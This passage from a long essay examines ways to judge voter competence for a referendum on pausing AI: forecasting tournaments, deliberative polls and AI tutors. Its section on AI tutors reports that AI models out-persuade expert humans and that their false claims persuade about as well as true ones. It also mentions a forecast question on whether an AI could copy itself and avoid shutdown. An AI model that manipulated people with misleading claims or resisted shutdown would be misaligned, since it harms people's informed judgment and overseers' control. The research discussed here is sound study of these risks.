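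Suppose a country has equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates and votes on keeping an AI pause. Half the graduates know the answers, and 70% of these support the pause, as do 60% of the other graduates. Only a tenth of non-graduates know the answers, and 50% of these support the pause, as do 60% of the rest. Support among the whole public is 62%. An exam would raise it to 67%, because most of the people who passed would be graduates. The simulated oracle would instead give 60%, because it assumes that all graduates would vote like informed graduates and all non-graduates like informed non-graduates. In a survey of 1,000 people, however, only 50 would be informed non-graduates. The margin of error on their support would be about 14 percentage points, which could move the final figure by seven points.

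The political scientist Larry Bartels used this approach on six US presidential elections. He estimated that incumbents did almost five percentage points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better, but the same candidates would have won. Scott Althaus applied it to opinions on policy and found an average shift of 6.5 points. Ahlstrom-Vij tried it on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a survey with six knowledge questions. Support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%, but the size of the rise depended on which personal details he held constant. Support reached 55.7% when he left out party identity and union membership, and only 51.9% when he included a measure of authoritarian attitudes.

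The choice of test questions could matter even more. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks it matters little for ordinary politics, because people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. This reasoning works well for elections, although Martin Gilens found in 2001 that general tests of political knowledge miss much of the effect of specific facts, such as whether crime is rising. It is weaker for AI, because the most concerned experts in Field's survey knew more about safety but slightly less about machine learning. A test of safety concepts would therefore make the simulated public more worried, while a test of machine learning might make it less worried.

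The method also treats a difference between informed and uninformed people as the effect of knowledge. In Field's survey, 35% of all respondents thought that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. If statisticians assumed that everyone had a good knowledge of scalable oversight and made no other adjustments, they would predict 15%, the figure for respondents who already had it. But if those respondents studied the subject because they were worried, teaching it to everyone else might leave the figure near 35%. Adjusting for age, sex and income would not correct this, because people who study AI safety differ from others of the same age, sex and income in how worried they were to begin with.

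A hard test makes the estimate less reliable because very few people would get every answer right. Only 4% of Americans answered all nine questions correctly in 2023, so a simulated oracle based on those questions would estimate the views of the other 96% largely from a small and unusual group.

### How quickly the answers expire

Questions about what AI can do go out of date fastest. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult maths problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI systems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch had corrected the problems in June 2026, so the two scores are for different versions, but the corrections can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points. A citizen who had learned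 the right answer to a question about AI's mathematical ability from a 2025 study guide would have got it wrong a year later.

Other facts can change within weeks. For about three weeks in October 2026, OpenAI was running its most advanced training again but had not announced it. Examiners at that time would have marked a citizen wrong for correctly saying that the training had resumed.

Definitions and the rules of probability stay correct much longer, but even a basic explanation of the technology can become incomplete. In 2023 the correct answer about how language models work was that they use word patterns and relationships learned from internet text. Companies now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. This matters for the risk because a model might learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended.

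Sidoti and Vogels kept one of their questions from going out of date by asking who was running Tesla and Twitter in April 2023. Elon Musk had stepped down as Twitter's chief executive before they published the results, but he was still the correct answer. Dates would also keep an AI exam accurate, though citizens could then pass by knowing what AI could do last year. Examiners could instead write new questions just before each vote and make everyone take the exam again. That would leave little time to check the questions for mistakes, and people with full-time jobs outside AI would find it harder to keep up than people who work on it.

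## Forecasting accuracy as a measure of competence

Examiners can't mark answers to disputed questions about AI, but they can sometimes wait to see who was right. A country could ask citizens for forecasts instead of testing their knowledge. For example, it could ask them for the probability that an AI system will reach a certain score by December. Those with the best records would vote on whether to pause AI development. Nobody would have to agree on the answers in advance, and people who had memorised many facts but judged badly would fail.

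### The Brier score

To rank forecasters, examiners need to turn their probabilities into a score. A common method is the Brier score:

Score = (1/n) × the sum of (f − o)² over all n questions.

f is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A person who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

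Suppose Anna and Ben each make three forecasts for the coming year.

| Event | Did it happen? | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company delays a model over safety | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Congress passes a pause on AI training | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| An AI system leads a published ranking of forecasters | No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
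| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.27 |

Ben was closer on two of the three questions, but he was so confident in the wrong answer to the third that he scored worse overall than if he had said 50% each time.

The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Anna believes an event has probability q and reports f, she should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (f − q)². Her report affects only the second term, which is lowest, at zero, when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

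A pass mark would weaken that incentive. Suppose there are ten unrelated events, each 70% likely, and the pass mark is 0.10. A candidate who honestly says 70% every time passes only if all ten happen, a 3% chance. A candidate who exaggerates to 90% passes if at least nine happen, a 15% chance. Examiners could avoid this by giving each candidate a chance of admission that rises steadily as her score improves, but then the exam would be partly a lottery.

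The best evidence that some people forecast unusually well comes from a contest run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, combined its members' forecasts and was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues called the team's most accurate members superforecasters. These members had shown their skill on questions that were answered within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost.

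### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 participants about threats to human survival. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

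The organisers looked for experts by writing to universities, companies and think tanks and asking their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks.

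Karger says these experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the full report quoted in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many effective altruists worry about AI. But some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part. Three superforecasters turned Karger down because they thought the risks were small and the experts were wrong.

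Paying people for accuracy about the year 2100 is difficult. For the short-run questions, the Institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule. On the long-run questions, participants gave their own view and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and were rewarded for predicting well. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger's team found that rewarding such predictions improved short-run forecasts about as much as paying for correct answers. But for extinction, this method mainly measures how well people understand others' opinions, because a person who perfectly predicts a mistaken group still earns the full reward.

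The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and finally showed each team what the others had concluded. Teammates voted on whose explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times as high. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so persuasion may not explain the whole change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group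 materially changed the other's views, and suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Worried and sceptical participants also remained far apart after a smaller Forecasting Research Institute project in 2023.

The two groups disagreed less about the technology itself. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters put this at 2% or 3%. Participants who worried less about AI tended to expect regulation to slow development, or people to choose not to use dangerous systems. A good record of predicting AI test scores is weak evidence that someone is right about how governments and companies will behave.

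### The first check on accuracy

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how the two groups did. For the four questions about AI progress, the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
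| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If we treat the Olympiad result as one yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

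On climate technology, the superforecasters did better than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. The superforecasters seem to have generally expected less change, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. An entry test would therefore have favoured the experts if its questions were about AI, and the superforecasters if they were about green technology.

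Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple methods do well on both.

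The Institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is good for fairness, because a test of accuracy would probably not be a hidden test of opinion, as an exam on AI safety concepts might be. But it also means that choosing the most accurate quarter of the participants would have produced an electorate with much the same spread of views about extinction. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the experts thought 9% likely and the superforecasters 1%.

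### The expert panel

Since the summer of 2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts account for roughly equal shares of the variation in the experts' forecasts. Better information for each expert might therefore still leave a lot of disagreement.

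The panel's forecasts have also been too cautious in at least one case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Later scores could be lower because the problems change, but the Institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

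This does not show that the experts also underestimate the chance of extinction, since they could still be right about how easily people can control AI even if they are wrong about how fast it improves. It does show that a short record can be misleading. In years when AI improves quickly, people who always expect rapid progress will build up excellent records, whether they have studied the evidence or are merely enthusiastic, and they will go on predicting rapid progress even if it stops.

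Asking the same question again can show whether people revise their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, in which the Institute repeated a question for the first time. The question came from the first wave and was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Examiners could do the same to see who changes a forecast, but they would have to wait for the outcome to learn whether the change was an improvement.

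### Forecasting an event with no precedent

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. Feedback on accuracy comes too slowly, and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome. Karger later told Rodriguez and Harris that it was "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

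The Brier score barely distinguishes between the two groups' final estimates, and nobody will be able to calculate it if AI has killed everyone. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% will score 0.00001. This difference is far smaller than the penalty for one careless answer about the price of gold.

Many similar cases would solve the problem, but we have only one. If 100 separate planets each faced a 3% risk of extinction, all of them would survive only about 5% of the time, compared with about 68% of the time if the risk were 0.38%. An observer who saw every planet survive would have good reason to trust the superforecasters. With a single planet, survival is by far the most likely result under either estimate, so the observer would learn almost nothing from it.

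Yet the choice between the estimates could decide the vote. The voter in the earlier example accepts a risk of up to 0.5%. Assuming a pause would remove all of the risk, she should vote to end it if she believes the superforecasters and to keep it if she believes the experts. The two groups' near-term scores give her no reason to believe one group over the other.

People may not mean the small probabilities they give. Karger's team surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without having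 a particular figure in mind. Nobody has run this test on the experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway.

### Telling skill from luck

Even on ordinary questions, a short record can be misleading. Suppose every event on a test is 70% likely. A good forecaster always says 70%, and an overconfident one always says 85%. After 10 questions, the overconfident forecaster has the better Brier score 38% of the time. This falls to 15% after 38 questions, the number the Institute could check, and to 5% after about 100. Smaller differences in skill would take more questions to detect.

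These figures also assume that the questions are unrelated. The tournament's four AI questions were closely related, since faster progress in language models would raise the scores on all of them. A hundred questions about AI might therefore contain only as much information as a few dozen unrelated ones. Contests between groups can be noisy too. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI programs in all four quarterly contests, but the margin of error in the last quarter of 2024 was wide enough to include a tie.

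If a whole country took the test, some people would pass by luck alone. If a million people answered 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 200 of them would get at least 18 right.

Hardly any citizens have a forecasting record that examiners could use, so a government would have to build nearly all of these records from scratch. The tournament asked for at least 36 hours of work, and one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast. Someone with two jobs and small children could perhaps find an afternoon for a written exam but not a few hours every week for months, so the demographic objection would be stronger here. The standard could also be very hard to meet, since the educated members of the public who answered the tournament's questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

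Candidates could easily cheat, because nobody can supervise them for a year. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so a citizen could do very well by copying a published median. Copying might even be sensible, like Sally voting as her clever sister recommends, but it would not show that the citizen could judge a question without a published median.

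### Calibration as a general skill

Defenders of forecasting tests can reply that the tests measure habits that help with any question. One is calibration, which means that events a person gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Another is willingness to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives. A voter with both habits should be less likely to treat a guess as a certainty and more willing to admit that last year's view of AI was wrong.

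There is some evidence for this. The superforecasters earned their reputation on politics and economics, yet in 2022 they roughly matched the experts on the experts' own subjects, except on the AI questions, which are the most relevant to the vote. The recruitment notice also mentions a training module that raised accuracy in a randomised trial, which suggests that people can learn part of the skill. The tournament's results on extinction show little sign of willingness to revise, since the superforecasters moved only from 0.5% to 0.38% after four months of argument. They may have been stubborn, or heard no argument good enough to change their minds.

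A more modest test would look for bad calibration instead of the best forecasters. Examiners could ask about rare events with known frequencies and mark the answers the same day. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Karger warns that it is a leap from risks like this to AI extinction, which has no record of past cases. Still, people who can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million will struggle to weigh any estimate of the risk from AI, and practice with questions like these would take very little of a pre-voter's week.

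## Experiments on teaching people about AI risk

Pre-voters would spend a small part of their week practising with probabilities and the rest on briefings, experts and discussion. López-Guerra expects them to choose better afterwards because they will know more. But teaching can change opinions as well as knowledge, and sometimes for bad reasons. Suppose a pre-voter hears ten true facts about the dangers of AI and none about its benefits. She will do better on a test and will probably be keener on a pause. Ten true facts about the benefits might have raised her score just as much and moved her vote the opposite way.

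A person learns when she comes to know something true and relevant. Persuasion is worrying when she would have changed her mind just as readily if the information had been false or one-sided. To tell the two apart, researchers need at least a knowledge test and a question about opinions, both given before and after the teaching. They also need a control group of similar people who answer the same questions but get no teaching. The effect of the teaching is then

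Effect = (after − before, among the people taught) − (after − before, among the controls).

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as changes caused by a week of alarming news. It does not show whether people changed their opinions because of what they learned.

### Two months of argument between committed people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. According to the Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in the field, whom the organisers found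 through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

For eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy.

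| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Nearly all the change in estimates came from the worried participants, and the discussions may not have caused it. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. A control group of worried experts who did not join the discussions might have lowered their estimates just as much.

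Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did the two groups disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The median participant on each side put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long it would take AI to get far beyond human ability in every relevant area
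- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

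The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The change is small because people already expect most of what is likely to happen. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, the Institute describes a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. Her estimate would drop to about 6% if the event happened and rise to about 30% if, as she expects, it didn't.

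Extensive teaching can therefore improve committed people's knowledge of the other side's case while barely changing their opinions. This also happens outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed from various adversarial collaborations said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. An AI safety engineer and an AI company's lobbyist drawn as pre-voters would probably keep their views.

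The project provides very little evidence about people outside it. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and most had thought about forecasting or AI for years. A lottery would mostly draw people who had never tried to estimate the chance of extinction and had no reputation to protect or colleagues to disappoint by changing their minds. The participants recognised that colleagues influenced them. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their estimates.

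People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. An experiment that recorded only probabilities would not detect this agreement, so organisers should also ask how people would vote.

### A public talk at Harvard

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 is closer to what a pre-voter might experience, although it lasted only about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies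 carried on largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Kestin and Soares grouped the audience by how much they had previously heard or read about the subject, and found that the estimates of those who knew least changed most.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
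|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

Kestin and Soares did not use a control group, test the audience's knowledge or survey the audience again later. People who have just heard a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. In Field's experiment, which had a comparison group, short readings on AI risk produced no clear change in concern.

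The material was only partly balanced. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, such as whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. But the only invited speaker was Soares, who co-wrote both the book under discussion and the study, and nobody on stage was assigned to argue that the risk was small.

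The estimates also give reason to doubt that the newcomers were simply catching up with people who knew more. The two groups' estimates were similar before the talk, but the newcomers' tended to be higher afterwards. If the talk had merely taught them what well-read people already knew, their estimates should have stayed close to the well-read group's. This is suggestive at best, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only at the end, and someone who had just heard a lot of surprising arguments might have decided that she had known very little before.

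The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. That is an odd result for good teaching on this subject, because learning how widely experts disagree about extinction could reasonably make people less sure of their own estimates.

### Deliberative polls on AI

Deliberative polls offer better evidence, particularly when they have a control group, which citizens' assemblies usually lack. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of two one-day events that researchers held in Norway in June and September 2022. One co-author, James Fishkin, developed deliberative polling. After the usual reading, participants discussed with each other and with experts whether the government should use AI to decide where refugees settle, which people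 on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole.

The supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) gives answers from 118 participants and 89 controls. The controls' support for using AI hardly changed. Participants' support rose by 0.85 to 1 point more than the controls' on a seven-point scale, depending on the use, which is enough to move a typical person from neutral to "support somewhat".

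Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI also rose, though by less. The average improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.01 among the controls. The gain over the controls was about half a point for knowledge of how the government currently settles refugees and how it handles sick leave. Nobody took a test, so some participants may have felt better informed without being so. The researchers did not survey people again months later, so we don't know how long the gains or the new opinions lasted.

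Arnesen and colleagues link the two changes, saying that participants became more supportive after they learned more. The experiment shows that the event as a whole increased both knowledge and support, but not that the knowledge caused the support. Participants might have become more supportive of AI because the experts seemed sensible, or because others at their table liked the idea.

A government also could not assume that the participants resembled the public. The researchers invited about 24,000 randomly drawn people and recruited 207. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone invited, and they were more likely to have voted in the last national election. Adjusting for age, sex and county barely changed the results, but the adjustment did not cover education or interest in politics.

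*Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, reports that other deliberative polls have also made people more positive about AI. It analyses a later poll in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Stanford University ran with Meta, a company that builds AI. Teaching made people more favourable to AI in Norway but more afraid of it at Harvard. These results don't conflict, because using an algorithm to choose refugees' homes has little to do with extinction. But a week of teaching about a pause would have to cover both AI's benefits and its dangers, and the time given to each could affect the vote even if every statement were true.

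Organisers could at least find out which part of the week changes people's minds. In a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, the organisers surveyed participants before they received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after three days of deliberation. This let them separate the effect of the material from the effect of the discussion.

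Trying out a briefing on simulated citizens would be much cheaper, but this does not seem to work yet. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun the Korean poll with AI agents modelled on the survey records of real participants. The agents did not match the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

### AI tutors

A government might use chatbots for some of the teaching. A chatbot can answer a pre-voter's questions for hours, at whatever level she needs, and would cost far less than an expert. This would slightly weaken the case for a lottery, although teaching the whole public would still take up 200 million people's time.

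Chatbots seem to teach people about politics. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025) found in randomised trials that people who researched a political topic with a chatbot learned almost exactly as much as people who searched the internet. Taylor and Richey (*AI chatbots and political learning*) ran two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, and found that chatbot users learned more than people with no outside help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

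The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that people gained knowledge even when researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive. This is good news for anyone worried that chatbots misinform people. But it also means that a rise in test scores doesn't show that a government's tutor is neutral, because a tutor trying to persuade people can raise scores too.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive such a tutor could be. In the study, either an AI model or a human tried to persuade people in Britain to take a particular position on a policy question, in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about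 eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI models moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary persuaders did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Suppose 52% of pre-voters want to keep an AI pause and a tutor argues for ending it. If the tutor converted people at the same rate as the AI models and nobody moved the other way, support for the pause would fall to 27%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because opinions about AI may be firmer than opinions about the policies in the experiment and pre-voters would also hear the other side, but even a much smaller effect could decide a close vote.

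The models seem to have won by supplying more information. Their messages averaged about 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took a minute and a half to write. The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information, which they had found to work best in an earlier study. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes that study, which had nearly 77,000 participants. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

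So the AI persuaded people by doing what a tutor does. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that people were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from the false ones. People whose AI partner had made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that it had made things up. A pre-voter's sense of having learned something is therefore poor evidence that she has, which also counts against relying on self-ratings like those in Norway.

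When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This matters less for a lottery, because pre-voters would vote at the end of the week, while the effect was still strong. But the country could be bound by a decision that the pre-voters no longer agreed with months later.

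A tutor that is not instructed to persuade may be less dangerous. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either a policy topic or travel with one of six AI models. The policy questions came from four earlier deliberative polls, one of them about AI chatbots. People who discussed policy tended to change their opinions in the same direction as participants in the original polls, while the control group, who discussed travel, did not. Models from different companies had similar effects.

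Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was broadly healthy, since deliberative polls expose people to balanced material and opposing views. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models and the polls could share a bias, because experts helped prepare the polls' briefing material and models learn from a great deal of expert writing. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chats left it practically unchanged. Pre-voters who learned mainly from a tutor might miss whatever people gain from discussing an issue with someone who disagrees.

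AI could instead help people prepare for that conversation. In the experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI's help before a group discussion, while others used fixed prompts or had no such preparation. On average, opinions moved about as far in all three conditions, which the paper takes as a sign that the AI did not steer anyone. This inference is weak because the average ignores direction. It is the same whether two people both move one point towards a pause or move one point in opposite directions, so a tutor that pushed everyone the same way could pass this check. The groups that had prepared with the AI also ended up closest together, and if they had all picked up the same mistake, their agreement would make it harder to notice, as with a shared briefing.

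### Ways to separate learning from persuasion

The most useful measure would be to write rival briefings and assign them at random. One team would make the best honest case for keeping the pause and another the best honest case for ending it. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a trial, with 500 reading each briefing, and that the results look like this:

| | Read the case for keeping the pause | Read the case for ending it |
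|---|---|---|
| Test score before | 50% | 50% |
| Test score after | 70% | 70% |
| Would keep the pause, before | 52% | 52% |
| Would keep the pause, after | 62% | 47% |

The two groups learned equally well, as measured by the test, but would make opposite decisions. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points between groups of this size, so most of the 15-point gap must come from what each team chose to include and how it argued. An organiser who used only one briefing would have seen test scores rise and concluded that the teaching had worked.

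Each group would then read the other briefing and answer again. If support for the pause ended up at 55% in both groups, the order would not matter and organisers could use the two briefings together with some confidence. If a gap remained, people would probably be holding on to what they read first. A government would have to run this trial before the binding vote, with people who would not be voting, since it could hardly let anyone vote after reading only one side. The trial would also need a control group that read no briefing, to show whether the 55% came from the teaching or from that month's news. Even if the two groups agreed, that would not prove the briefings right, because both teams might have made the same mistake.

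Organisers could apply the same method to single facts by leaving one out of half the briefings, for instance that nobody outside OpenAI had verified its security fixes. If the people who read that fact became more likely than the others to keep the pause, and a test showed that they had understood it, the fact would be the most likely explanation. This would be much stronger evidence of learning than a general rise in scores alongside a general change in opinion. The method would work only for facts important enough to change a noticeable number of votes.

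Participants could also state their estimate of the risk and the highest risk they would accept, before and after being taught. Facts about AI should mainly affect the estimate. If a tutor is supposed to teach only facts but people become willing to accept a 5% risk instead of 0.5%, something other than facts has probably influenced them. This would not prove that the tutor did more than teach facts, since a person might sensibly change her limit after talking to a neighbour who is waiting for a new medicine.

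Another precaution is to leave some weeks between the teaching and the vote, then repeat the test and the opinion question. If an opinion fades while the knowledge remains, the knowledge probably did little to produce it. But the delay would give lobbyists time to find the pre-voters, so lobbying could replace the teaching as a source of persuasion.

AI tutors need checks too. Organisers could keep every conversation and have independent people check the tutor's claims for accuracy and omissions. They could also give each pre-voter two tutors that argue opposite sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes a test of this arrangement on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The test compares two opposing AI advisers with a single adviser that argues for the right answer only half the time, and the judges include both believers and sceptics. Researchers can score the judges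 because they already know which claims are true. They don't know the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so they could test opposing tutors only on related factual questions.

Slowing the tutor down would make it less persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, but people who talked to the slower models also felt they had learned less. People are poor judges of how much they have learned, so organisers would have to test whether they had actually learned less.

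## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Several universities and governments have selected citizens at random, taught them about AI and asked for their advice. These citizens' assemblies test parts of the enfranchisement lottery, but not its binding vote. They show who accepts the invitation, how people use what they learn and which problems they choose to discuss.

### The Swiss assembly of November 2025

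One of the best documented assemblies took place in French-speaking Switzerland. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held it with the University of Geneva and described it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over, asking them to complete a survey about AI and say whether they would spend four days at an assembly. The survey received 734 responses, and 177 of the respondents volunteered, about 2.5% of those invited.

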